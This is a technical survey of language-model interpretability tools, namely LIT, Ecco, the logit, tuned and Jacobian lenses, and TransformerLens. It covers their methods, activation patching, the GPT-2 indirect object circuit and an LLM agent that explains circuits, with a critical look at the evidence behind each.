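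Tenney and colleagues suspected that the incorrect phrase came from the training data. As in Seq2Seq-Vis, they searched for training examples with similar hidden states in the decoder, the part of T5 that writes the summary. The 25 nearest examples contained "captain" 34 times, "former" 16 times and "replaced by" three times. They concluded that these examples suggested a strong prior towards the phrase.

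This is the weakest of the three results. The search retrieves similar examples, so a summary about a sports captain will bring up other texts about captains. To tell whether these counts are unusual, one would need to compare them with the counts for sports stories that T5 summarized correctly. Even then, similarity wouldn't prove that these examples caused the mistake. The direct test would be to retrain the model without them and see whether it still makes the mistake, which takes far more computation than a search.

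### From language to learning

LIT gradually took over much of what the What-If Tool did. According to *Releases*, the version history kept by Google's People + AI Research (PAIR) team, version 0.4 added preliminary support for images and tables, along with plots of how a prediction changes as one feature varies. It could also adjust classification thresholds to satisfy different definitions of fairness. Version 0.5 raised the limit to 100,000 examples and changed the tool's name from Language Interpretability Tool to Learning Interpretability Tool. The team announced this version on its *lit annoucements* mailing list in December 2022.

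The current project page, PAIR's *Learning Interpretability Tool (LIT)*, rewords the three questions slightly. The 2020 paper listed attention among the ways to explain a single prediction, but the page now mentions only saliency maps and displays of the model's predictions.

The latest release in the version history is 1.3.1. Version 1.2 removed outdated demos, and 1.3 made it easier to run LIT on Google Cloud with large language models. Ecosyste.ms recorded changes to the code in May 2025, when the project had about 3,500 GitHub stars.

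### Sequence Salience: debugging a prompt

The largest recent addition is a panel for debugging prompts, described in *Interactive Prompt Debugging with Sequence Salience* (Tenney, Mullins and colleagues, 2024). Prompts can be hundreds or thousands of tokens long, and scores for single tokens are hard to read at that length, so the panel lets the user group tokens into words, sentences or paragraphs. The user selects part of the model's answer, and the panel shades the earlier text according to its gradient scores. These can be calculated as the gradient's L2 norm or as gradient × input, both of which are fast enough for interactive use.

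In one example, a developer gives Google's Gemma model three sample restaurant recommendations and asks it to write another. For a customer who can't eat eggs, Gemma says a quiche contains eggs but calls it "worth trying". The saliency map highlights the analysis in the second sample, which notes that an onion soup contains onions, which the customer dislikes. The next line mistakenly reads "You have to try it." The map led the developer to the right sample, but the developer still had to read beyond the highlighted line to find the error.

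The developer then adds an instruction to be clear about dietary restrictions, and Gemma answers "Not suitable for you". In the new map, this instruction and Gemma's own analysis of the dish have equally strong scores. Here the changed answer is better evidence of the edit's effect than the map is.

Another example shows why developers need to check the answer as well as the saliency map. Gemma got a school mathematics problem wrong, and its saliency scores were spread evenly over the earlier numbers. The developer suspected that the calculation markers in the prompt's worked examples were a distraction and removed them. The scores then concentrated on the relevant numbers, as the developer had hoped, but the answer was still wrong.

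Grouping the scores also gives long segments an advantage, because the panel adds up the scores in each segment and L2 norms are never negative. For example, thirty tokens with a score of 0.1 each total 3, while four tokens with 0.5 each total 2. Tenney and colleagues reported that this hadn't been a major problem in their examples, but they hadn't tested it systematically. They also acknowledged that most saliency methods don't causally predict a model's behaviour, and presented the scores as a guide to which parts of a prompt to edit.

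### Loading models from TransformerLens

Sequence Salience needs gradients, so, like the original LIT, it has difficulty getting access to a model's internals. Its developers recommend adding a function to the model's code that runs after each layer and can read the values there. TransformerLens, a library for mechanistic interpretability, already provides this access for many models. The documentation for its *transformer_lens.lit package* describes a wrapper that declares the specs and passes a model's predictions, hidden states, attention weights and gradients to LIT. The wrapper also supplies the table of token embeddings that HotFlip needs.

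A user can start LIT with a model such as GPT-2 small in a few lines of code. The package includes two datasets that mechanistic interpretability researchers often use, one with repeated phrases and one with sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a book to". The wrapper only sends recorded values to LIT, so changing an activation still requires writing code in TransformerLens.

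### Evidence from users

In *Prompt debugging with LIT*, Google recommends the tool to outside developers for debugging prompts and suggests that its visual interface can help policy and legal staff take part in examining a model. But the 2020 and 2024 papers rely on examples chosen by LIT's own developers, and neither includes a controlled study of whether people reach more accurate conclusions with the tool.

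*From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023), which several of LIT's developers co-wrote, provides the closest evidence. The researchers studied 18 people who worked with text models at a large technology company. The participants' tasks varied, but they had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, starting with how to formulate the problem. The researchers then showed early designs to seven practitioners and concluded that even self-described experts remain "perpetual intermediates" who benefit from regular instruction while they work. Tenney and colleagues cite this study as evidence that people can make sense of saliency scores when they have a specific task, which is a weaker claim than that their interpretations are correct.

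## Ecco: following a prediction through layers and neurons

LIT and the saliency toolkits mostly relate a model's output to its input. Jay Alammar built Ecco (2021) to show more of what happens in between, including in the feed-forward blocks, which the attention tools left out and which often hold two-thirds of a layer's parameters. Ecco is a Python library that runs in Jupyter notebooks and records a Hugging Face model's activations as the model generates text. The user can then see how each layer would have ranked a given word, or which groups of neurons were active on which tokens. Ecco also draws a saliency map for each generated token, using gradient × input with the L2 norm. Of the early toolkits, it is the closest to later mechanistic work because it follows a prediction through the model layer by layer.

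An earlier toolkit, *NeuroX* (Dalvi, Nortonsmith and colleagues, 2018), also concentrated on neurons, using "neuron" for a single activation in any kind of network. NeuroX can rank neurons by how well they predict a property, such as a word's position in the sentence, or by how strongly they correlate with neurons in other models trained for the same task. In translation models, the neurons ranked highest by correlation tracked the length and the end of the sentence. The user can list the words that activate a neuron most, switch the neuron off to see how much the translation worsens, or set it to a chosen value. Tools for single neurons are still scarce, and *ConceptTracer* (2026) calls this kind of analysis underexplored.

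### The logit lens

Ecco's layer-by-layer rankings use a method called the logit lens, from *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by a researcher who writes as nostalgebraist. Logits are the token scores that go into the softmax function. GPT-2 normally computes these scores only after its last layer, by normalizing the final hidden state and multiplying it by the unembedding matrix *W_U*, which has a column for each of the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary. The logit lens does the same to the hidden state *h_ℓ* after an earlier layer *ℓ*:

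$$\text{logits}_\ell=\mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

The result is a ranking of the whole vocabulary at every layer. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the top token is often sensible but wrong at first. For a text that breaks off at "GPT-3, an aut", some middle layers rank "oreceptor" first, and later layers change this to the correct "oregressive".

The logit lens would return nonsense if a network rotated its vectors after every layer and compensated for the rotation in the next one, even though the network's predictions would be exactly the same. Nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 doesn't do this because each layer adds its output to the existing vector, which tends to keep information in the same coordinates. Nostalgebraist also warned that the activations probably contain information that no ranking of tokens can reveal.

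### "The keys to the cabinet"

Alammar's example tests whether a model makes the verb agree with its subject. DistilGPT-2, a compressed GPT-2 with six layers, has to continue "The keys to the cabinet", and Ecco's `rankings_watch()` function shows how "is" and "are" rank at each layer. "Are" is correct because the subject is "keys", although the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Only the last layer ranks "are" above "is", and Alammar asked why the first five fail to do so.

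Layers that rank "is" above "are" may still contribute to the prediction of "are". Suppose the score for "is" stays at 6 throughout, while "are" starts at 2.7 and gains 0.6 in each of six layers. "Are" then scores 5.7 after the fifth layer and 6.3 after the sixth, so the order changes only at the last layer even though all six contribute equally.

"Is" may also lead early on because it is the more common word. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), Gupta, Yeung and colleagues applied a corrected version of the lens to four models, including the largest GPT-2. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer, but only about a third of the final ones. Around 80% of those early predictions had changed by the last layer. Gupta and colleagues think a model relies on word frequencies until it has gathered enough context.

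Alammar recommended using visualizations to build intuitions, then turning them into hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Here, the hypothesis might be that no information about the subject's number reaches the last position before layer six. One could test this by running the model again on "The key to the cabinet" and comparing the gap between the two scores at each layer with the gap for the original prompt. If the gaps already differ at layer three, the hypothesis is false, even if "is" has the higher score in both prompts.

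This comparison still wouldn't identify the parts of the model that choose the verb. Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues looked for them in five sizes of GPT-2, including DistilGPT-2, in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models* (2021). They used the same mediation method as Vig and colleagues' study of gender bias, setting one coordinate of a layer at a time to the value it has when the subject's number is reversed. They found two mechanisms for agreement. One is active only when the verb directly follows its subject, so the model presumably uses the other for "The keys to the cabinet".

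Finlayson and colleagues also found that GPT-2 preferred the correct verb more strongly after plural subjects than after singular ones, perhaps because it treats the plural form as the default. An early lead for "is" would suggest that the singular is the default, but the researchers tested ordinary verbs such as "approve", whose plural is also the base form.

### Corrections to the lens

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* that the logit lens works reasonably well on GPT-2 but poorly on several other models. In BLOOM and the smallest OPT model, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

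Even where the lens gives plausible results, it can consistently favour some tokens over others. Belrose and colleagues averaged its predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B over many texts and compared them with the model's average final predictions. At most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits, measured by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. For comparison, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A token may therefore rise in the ranking from layer to layer because the lens's bias against it shrinks, not because the text increasingly supports it.

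Their tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

Training adjusts the matrix *A_ℓ* and the vector *b_ℓ* to bring the result as close as possible to the model's final prediction, without changing the model. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens and predicted the final output better in every model tested. Removing the directions in the hidden state that most influenced the lens also tended to have a large effect on the model's output.

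With this training target, however, the tuned lens can learn to output the final answer early and miss the steps that lead to it, if the answer is predictable from an early hidden state. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) observed this and found the tuned lens less useful than the original lens for studying intermediate steps.

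They proposed the Jacobian lens, which multiplies the hidden state by a different matrix:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The matrix *J_ℓ* describes how a small change to the hidden state at position *t* affects the final hidden state at the same or a later position *t′*, averaged over positions and 1,000 texts. The logit lens is the special case where *J_ℓ* is the identity matrix, which leaves the hidden state unchanged.

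In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. Partway through the word "crookedly", the lens returned "nine" at some layers, "seven" at later ones, and the rest of the word in the last few. In another test, the model had to think of a sport, and "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When the researchers replaced the "Soccer" direction with the one for "Rugby", the model answered "Rugby". This makes the lens's reading much more credible, because it shows that the direction the lens found affects the answer.

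The Jacobian lens also has limits. Its results are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and its basic form can only return concepts that fit in a single token. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* describes it as useful for auditing models but an imperfect approximation. The lens may not help Ecco's users much. In *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*, a small test by a self-described beginner, the logit lens was better at recovering GPT-2 small's next token at all 11 layers. The test is weak evidence against the Jacobian lens because it fitted the lens on at most 150 texts, but it agrees with Belrose and colleagues' finding that the logit lens suits GPT-2.

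Any of these lenses can give an accurate reading that doesn't show which information the model uses. *PatchLens* (2026) points out that later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and that information the model relies on may never appear among the top tokens.

Gupta and colleagues show how to test a tuned lens reading with an intervention. On multiple-choice questions, the lens suggested that Pythia-6.9B first moves the options A to D to the top of the ranking and chooses between them in later layers. They copied the hidden state from a question about sentiment into a run on a multiple-choice question. When they copied it at an early layer, the model still answered with a letter, but when they copied it at a late layer, it answered "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the depth the lens had indicated.

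### Grouping neurons by when they fire

DistilGPT-2 has 3,072 feed-forward neurons in each of its six layers, or 18,432 in total, which is too many to inspect one by one. Ecco reduces them to a few groups with non-negative matrix factorization (NMF). It arranges the activations in a matrix *A*, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximates this as a product of two smaller matrices that contain no negative numbers:

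$$A\approx WH$$

Each row of *H* is a factor, which describes how active one group of neurons is on each token. *W* gives every neuron's weight in each group. Alammar illustrates this with a small matrix and some of its factors, one of which has the values 0, 1.2 and 0 on three tokens. The last column below shows the weights with which this factor reproduces the activations on token 2.

| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Weight on the factor |
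|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1.67 |
| Second | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Last | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |

For the first neuron, 1.67 × 1.2 gives 2. The last neuron also fires on token 1, so it needs a weight on a second factor. A neuron can therefore belong to several groups. Because no values are negative, the factors can't cancel each other out, and each can be read as a separate part of the total.

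Alammar applied NMF with ten factors to the first layer's activations on a passage from Dostoevsky's *Notes from Underground*. One factor was active mostly on pronouns. Others were active at the beginning, middle or end of the passage, which suggests that some neurons respond to position.

Alammar wrote only that the factor seems to correlate with pronouns, and this caution is justified because the result comes from one passage and the user chooses the number of factors. As with the neurons in Bolukbasi and colleagues' study, another text might suggest a different meaning. Pronouns are also few and very common, so neurons in the first layer could be responding to those particular words rather than to a grammatical class. A stricter test would keep the same group of neurons, run the model on new texts, and count both the pronouns the group misses and the other words it responds to.

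Later researchers train sparse dictionaries to find features, and these dictionaries also describe activations as sums of a few patterns. They usually contain thousands of features, and once researchers have trained them on large collections of text, they can apply them to new text. Ecco instead calculates a handful of factors for one passage and starts again for the next.

Matrix factorization has since returned as an alternative to these dictionaries. In *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) used a version that allows negative weights for neurons, because feed-forward activations can be negative. They kept only the largest weights in each group so that each feature depends on relatively few neurons. They extracted 100 to 400 features per layer from Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2, and used a language model to describe each feature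 from the texts that activated it most.

More than 75% of the features responded more strongly to new sentences about the described concept than to neutral ones, a rate comparable to that of existing sparse dictionaries. Shafran and colleagues then amplified each feature while the model continued the words "I think that". Their features did better than the dictionaries at moving the text towards the concept while keeping it fluent. These tests are better evidence than Ecco's coloured passage because they include new text and an intervention, although another language model graded the results. Features for related concepts, such as the days of the week, shared a core set of neurons and differed in a few others.

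### Parts of speech in BERT's feed-forward blocks

Alammar also used Ecco to measure how much grammatical information BERT's feed-forward neurons contain. Earlier studies had trained classifiers on BERT's hidden states, but Alammar knew of none that had trained them on these neurons. The data were 10,000 English tokens labeled by part of speech, two-thirds for training and one-third for testing. For each layer, Alammar trained one linear classifier on the 3,072 neuron activations and another on the hidden states.

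A classifier can score well by memorizing which tag each word usually has. To detect this, Alammar trained a second set of classifiers on a control task, in which every word has a random tag. A classifier can succeed at this task only by memorizing each word's tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones, so a high value indicates that the classifier used more than the words' identities. The table gives accuracy in percent and selectivity in percentage points, both averaged over five runs.

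| Layer | Neurons: accuracy | Neurons: selectivity | Hidden states: accuracy | Hidden states: selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | – | – | 87.6 | 6.1 |
| 0 | 90.5 | 9.1 | 92.2 | 13.6 |
| 1 | 93.3 | 14.8 | 93.6 | 17.9 |
| 2 | 87.3 | 35.9 | 94.2 | 20.9 |
| 3 | 84.7 | 34.6 | 94.7 | 23.9 |
| 4 | 94.2 | 18.9 | 94.9 | 27.5 |
| 11 | 87.9 | 36.5 | 89.0 | 36.7 |

The results for the embeddings show why the control is necessary. The classifier was 87.6% accurate, but it also got 81.5% of the random tags right, so most of its success could come from memorization.

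Alammar concluded that the neurons contain about as much part-of-speech information as the hidden states. In layers 2 and 3, however, accuracy on the neurons fell, to 84.7% in layer 3, while accuracy on the hidden states rose to 94.7%. Alammar found this intriguing and suggested that different feed-forward blocks may store different parts of the grammatical information, which the model then combines.

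The selectivity scores suggest another explanation. Between layers 1 and 3, accuracy on the real tags fell by 8.6 points, while accuracy on the random tags fell by 28.4 points, from 78.5% to 50.1%. The neurons in layers 2 and 3 may therefore carry much less information about which word is present but only slightly less about grammar. The hidden states don't show the same drop, which is unsurprising because they can retain what earlier layers added. We can't tell from either explanation whether BERT uses any of this information.

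### Status

Ecco's documentation lists six views, none of which lets the user change an activation, although NeuroX could already switch neurons off. In 2021, Ecco's saliency maps worked only with GPT-2 models, and its neuron analysis only with GPT-2, BERT and RoBERTa. Its PyPI page still describes the library as an alpha release of a research project that isn't ready for production. RepositoryStats, an automatic index of code repositories, dates the latest release, 0.1.2, to January 2022.

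## TransformerLens: reading and changing activations in code

Unlike Ecco, the Python library TransformerLens lets users change a model's activations as well as read them. Its creator, Neel Nanda, first released it in 2022.

### From Garçon to TransformerLens

The design comes from Garçon, an internal tool at the AI company Anthropic. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that researchers usually studied small models in notebooks, which no longer worked once a model was too large for a single computer. Garçon runs the model on a server and gives it named "probe points". A researcher can attach a function to any of these points, and whatever the function returns replaces the original value. The function can also summarize data on the server. For example, to find the texts that activate a neuron most, it can keep a running top ten instead of sending back activations for millions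 of texts.

Anthropic's interpretability team used Garçon for almost all its work, but the code was closely tied to the company's own systems. After leaving Anthropic, Nanda found plenty of open-source software for running and training models but very little for examining their internals. Nanda therefore wrote EasyTransformer, later renamed TransformerLens.

According to TransformerLens' documentation, the goal is to work out from a model's weights which algorithms it learned in training. On the podcast AXRP, Nanda compared this to recovering the source code of a compiled program. The library is also meant to keep the time between having an idea and seeing the result as short as possible, so that research feels like play. Nanda argued that many important questions need only a small model and an online notebook.

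### Hook points

Until version 3, TransformerLens loaded the trained weights of GPT-2 and other models into its own implementation of the transformer, called HookedTransformer. Every activation in HookedTransformer has a named hook point. The table shows four of these hook points for GPT-2 small and a ten-token text.

| Hook point | What it holds | Size |
|---|---|---|
| `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` | Each token's vector on entering the first layer | 10 × 768 |
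| `blocks.0.attn.hook_q` | Each head's query vectors | 10 × 12 × 64 |
| `blocks.0.attn.hook_pattern` | Each head's attention weights | 12 × 10 × 10 |
| `blocks.0.mlp.hook_post` | The feed-forward neurons | 10 × 3,072 |

PyTorch has its own hooks, but they attach to the input or output of a whole layer, so values computed inside the layer are harder to reach.

The function `run_with_cache()` runs the model and saves all its activations. This takes a lot of memory for large models or long texts, but the user can reduce it by saving only selected activations and stopping the run early. The other main function, `run_with_hooks()`, applies the user's own functions at chosen hook points. In the *Transformer Lens Main Demo Notebook*, Nanda uses it to set the value vectors of head 8 in GPT-2 small's first layer to zero. On one sentence, the model's average loss rises from 3.999 to 5.453, so the typical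 probability of the correct next token falls by a factor of about 4.3. The head seems important, but part of the rise in loss may come from the choice of zero, which is arbitrary.

The notebook also searches for induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated phrase by attending to the token that followed the current one last time. Nanda gives GPT-2 a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once, and measures how much each head attends 49 tokens back. Head 5 in layer 5 scores very high, which grammar and meaning can't explain because the tokens are random. Since all models share one implementation, the same code finds induction heads in DistilGPT-2 with little changed besides the model's name.

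Hooks can cause errors that are hard to notice. If a user's hook function crashes, the hook may stay in the model and affect later runs until the user calls `reset_hooks()`.

### Weight processing

When HookedTransformer loads a model, it also rewrites some of the weights to make them easier to analyze. Most of the changes concern layer normalization, which GPT-2 applies whenever a component reads a token's vector. The technical note *further comments* breaks normalization into four steps: subtract the vector's mean, divide by its size, multiply each coordinate by a learned scale *w*, and add a learned offset *b*. The component then multiplies the result by its weights *W* and adds a bias *B*. The scale and offset are linear operations, so TransformerLens can fold them into the weights and bias:

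$$W_{\text{eff}}=\mathrm{diag}(w)\,W,\qquad B_{\text{eff}}=B+bW$$

Suppose the vector is (1, −1) after the division, the scale is (2, 3), the offset is (0.5, 0), and a neuron has weights (4, 1) and no bias. Scaling and adding the offset gives (2.5, −3), so the neuron receives 4 × 2.5 − 3 = 7. After folding, the weights are (8, 3) and the bias is 2, so the neuron still receives 8 − 3 + 2 = 7. The neuron's sensitivities to the first and second coordinates are in the ratio 8 to 3, but someone reading the original weights would think the ratio was 4 to 1.

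TransformerLens also centres weights. Every component subtracts the mean of a token's vector before using it, so the mean has no effect, and the library removes it from everything that writes to the vector. The mean of the logits has no effect on the output probabilities either, so the library centres the logits too. For example, softmax gives the same probabilities for logits of 3, 2 and 1 as for the centred values 1, 0 and −1.

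The processed model makes the same predictions, but its hidden states and logits differ from those of the Hugging Face version. This can cause problems when comparing results between libraries or reusing a classifier trained on the original hidden states. Folding can't remove the division by the vector's size, because that operation isn't linear.

Folding also turns the offset of GPT-2's final normalization into a fixed bonus or penalty for each token in the vocabulary, which makes the model's bias toward some tokens visible. "John" gets a bonus of 2.90 and "Mary" 1.60, so "John" is about 3.7 times as likely as "Mary" when nothing else separates them. An experiment in which "John" is always the right answer would therefore overestimate how well GPT-2 uses the sentence.

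### Activation patching

Activation patching is the swap between runs that Vig and colleagues used to study gender bias. The usual example is indirect object identification. A model should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". If "Mary gave" replaces "John gave", the answer should be "John". The researcher calls the original sentence the clean prompt and the altered one the corrupted prompt, and proceeds as follows:

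1. Run the model on the clean prompt and cache its activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt.
3. Run it on the corrupted prompt again, replacing one activation with its value from the clean run.
4. Calculate how much of the clean result the replacement restores.

In TransformerLens, the replacement takes a few lines of code. This function copies the vector at position 10, where the second clause's "John" or "Mary" stands:

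```python
def patch(activation, hook):
    activation[:, 10] = clean_cache[hook.name][:, 10]
    return activation
```

The researcher passes it to `run_with_hooks()` with the name of a hook point, such as `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre`.

The score is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Suppose it is 3.5 in the clean run, −3.5 in the corrupted run and 1.4 in the patched run:

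$$\text{recovery}=\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{1.4-(-3.5)}{3.5-(-3.5)}=\frac{4.9}{7}=0.70$$

The patch has closed 70% of the gap. GPT-2's fixed bonus for "John" shifts all three scores equally, so it cancels out.

Recoveries from different places don't add up to 1. Before the first layer, the two runs differ only at position 10, so copying that vector reproduces the clean run exactly and gives a recovery of 1. If the information is still at position 10 three layers later, copying the vector there will give a recovery near 1 again.

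Nanda's notebook does this for every layer and position, using a similar pair of sentences with logit differences of 4.276 and −2.738. Up to layer 7, only the position of the repeated name matters. Heads in layers 7 and 8 then move the information to the last token. The map shows where the information is, but not which heads move it or what they do with it.

### The indirect object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Wang, Variengien and colleagues used EasyTransformer to answer those questions for GPT-2 small. Most of them worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Their test sentences came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. Across 100,000 sentences, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. The right name's probability averaged only 49%, since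 other words can also follow "gave a drink to". That may be why *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), which still uses this task, reports only 79.7% accuracy.

Ordinary patching can't distinguish a head that affects the output directly from one that only influences later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which replaces a head's output along chosen paths and leaves its other effects unchanged. They took the replacement values from sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, none of them repeated. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads those depend on, and so on back to the start.

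They ended up with a circuit of 26 heads in seven classes. The table describes them for the sentence about Mary and John.

| Class | Attends from | Attends to | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token | "went" | First "John" | Records at "went" which word came before |
| Duplicate token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals a repeated name and where it first appeared |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Sends a similar signal by another route |
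| S-inhibition | Last "to" | Second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | Last "to" | "Mary" | Raises the score of "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | Last "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | Last "to" | Varies | Takes over if the name movers are missing |

On average, 59% of the three name movers' attention went to the right name. To check that these heads copy the name, Wang and colleagues passed 1,000 name vectors through each head's weights and projected the results onto the vocabulary. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This check goes further than Vig's drawing of the head that linked "She" to the nurse, because it tests what the head outputs as well as where it attends.

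The four S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8, where the notebook's map shows the information moving. They mostly pass on the position of the first "John" and, to a lesser extent, the name itself. When the researchers altered this position in the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the repeated name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

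If GPT-2 finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, as the circuit suggests, repeating both names should cause more errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted sentences such as "Mary had a good day" before the final clause, GPT-2 preferred the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. The figure was 0.4% when the extra sentence mentioned "John" instead, so the added length wasn't the cause. They acknowledged that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit.

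### Is the circuit complete?

Wang and colleagues tested the whole circuit by knocking out every attention head outside it, replacing each head's output with its average over the three-name sentences. Replacing outputs with zero had given noisy results. The remaining circuit kept 87% of the full model's logit difference, a shortfall of 0.46.

This result is weaker than it sounds because both figures are averages, so sentences where the circuit scores too high can cancel out those where it scores too low. A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative name movers, came even closer to the full model, within 0.1.

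Redundancy is a more serious problem for patching in general. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5% because the backup heads took over. Someone who tests one head at a time can therefore easily underestimate its role. The researchers suspected that GPT-2 learned to compensate because its training randomly switched off parts of the network, but they didn't test this.

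They designed a completeness test to catch such cases. It removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model, then compares the two logit differences. If the full model's logit difference stays much higher, the model must be using something that the circuit lacks. The 26 heads have about 67 million possible subsets, so they could try only a few. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced small gaps for the 26-head circuit, while the smaller circuit failed these tests. But a search for the heads whose removal would cause the largest gap found sets with a gap of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's original logit difference. The smaller circuit did about equally badly in this search.

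Wang and colleagues reported this failure themselves. The separate experiments on each class still support the main steps of the explanation, from detecting the repeated name to copying the other one, but don't show that these 26 heads are everything the model uses. The study also left out the feed-forward blocks, although GPT-2 can't do the task with all of them after the first layer knocked out.

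The result of patching also depends on the corrupted prompt. In the worked example above, both prompts repeat a name. A head that only detects that some name occurs twice would produce the same output in both runs and get a recovery of 0, even if the task depends on it. Wang and colleagues' three-name sentences avoid this problem because they don't repeat a name. They keep the same grammar, so patching still doesn't reveal components that handle only grammar. This was deliberate, since the aim was to explain the choice between two names.

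It's also unclear how far the findings extend beyond GPT-2 small. In a first look at GPT-2 medium, a few heads again had most of the direct effect on the output, but not all of them attended to the names. Wang and colleagues defended narrow studies like theirs by comparing them to biologists' work on model organisms, which often leads to discoveries about other species.

### Version 3: wrapping models instead of rewriting them

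Using a single implementation meant that somebody had to fit each new architecture into it. In *TransformerLens 3.0*, Larson (2026) called this the library's biggest problem. Any difference from the Hugging Face version could introduce a bug, and requests for new models came in faster than volunteers could add them. Version 2 launched with about two dozen model families.

Version 3, released in April 2026, introduces TransformerBridge, which runs the original Hugging Face model and adds hook points to it. Each architecture needs an adapter, code that identifies the model's components, such as the embedding, attention heads and feed-forward blocks. GPT-2, for example, computes queries, keys and values in one operation, and the adapter separates them so that users can hook each one. Larson has started work on a tool that uses Anthropic's Claude to draft new adapters.

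According to its current documentation, TransformerLens supports more than 9,000 models from over 50 architecture families. Most are variants that share an adapter, so the total is a poor guide to how many have been tested individually. The developers compare the adapters' outputs with Hugging Face's and publish a list of the models they have checked end to end. The automatic checks don't yet cover Mamba, a non-transformer architecture, but it has separate tests.

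The new version leaves the original weights unchanged by default. To get the old folding and centring, users must call `enable_compatibility_mode()`. The migration guide calls this the biggest change in behaviour. It is easy to miss because an old script may still run and produce the same predictions while its intermediate values differ. Anyone repeating an earlier analysis of logits or weights should check this setting first.

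Hook points also have new names. For example, `blocks.0.hook_resid_pre` is now `blocks.0.hook_in`, though the old name still works. HookedTransformer remains available throughout version 3, but TransformerLens' *Model Tables* warns that the next major version will remove it. The bridge launched without the old option to split a model across several GPUs, which large models often need.

### Maintenance and funding

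Nanda has not been closely involved in the library for some time. Joseph Bloom maintained it, followed by Bryce Meyer, who designed much of version 3. Jonah Larson, a software engineer who had worked with Meyer, took over as main maintainer in February 2026.

The work on TransformerBridge depended on small donations. On Manifund, a site for funding charitable projects, the developers asked for $10,000 to pay Meyer for two months and $3,000 for another contributor. A total of $30,000 would keep Meyer on the project for the rest of 2025. Nanda, who had suggested the application, paid for two months and disclosed a conflict of interest as the library's creator. Another supporter noted that more than 500 public code repositories relied on TransformerLens, including some from Meta and Redwood Research. Meyer later reported that full-time development was funded until the end of the year.

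### Language models as users

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) presents HyVE, a language model agent that uses TransformerLens to explain what each component does in a circuit that has already been located. HyVE examines a component's activations, proposes a role for it, and then writes code to test that hypothesis with an intervention, using helper functions built on TransformerLens. If the test refutes the hypothesis, HyVE can try again, with up to three attempts per component.

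The researchers tested HyVE on 84 circuits with 163 components. The circuits came from small transformers trained to follow known programs, such as one that calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x", so the correct role of each component was known. They left out the indirect object task because a model may remember the answer. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes an answer in which GPT-5 describes the main classes of heads in the circuit for that task but credits the work to Anthropic.

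HyVE had to sort each component into one of five types, describe its role, and work out the task of the whole circuit. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro graded its descriptions and its account of the task, and the lower grade counted. The table shows the results for four models.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Component types correct | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
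| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Tasks identified | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The scores for component types look better than they are, because 72 of the 163 components belong to the same type. An agent that always chose that type would be right 44% of the time.

On a sample of 17 components, GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, scoring 1.71 out of 2 to Claude's 1.24, but almost half of its code failed to run. Common mistakes included mixing up array dimensions, calling TransformerLens functions incorrectly, and miscounting positions because the library adds a marker to the start of a text.

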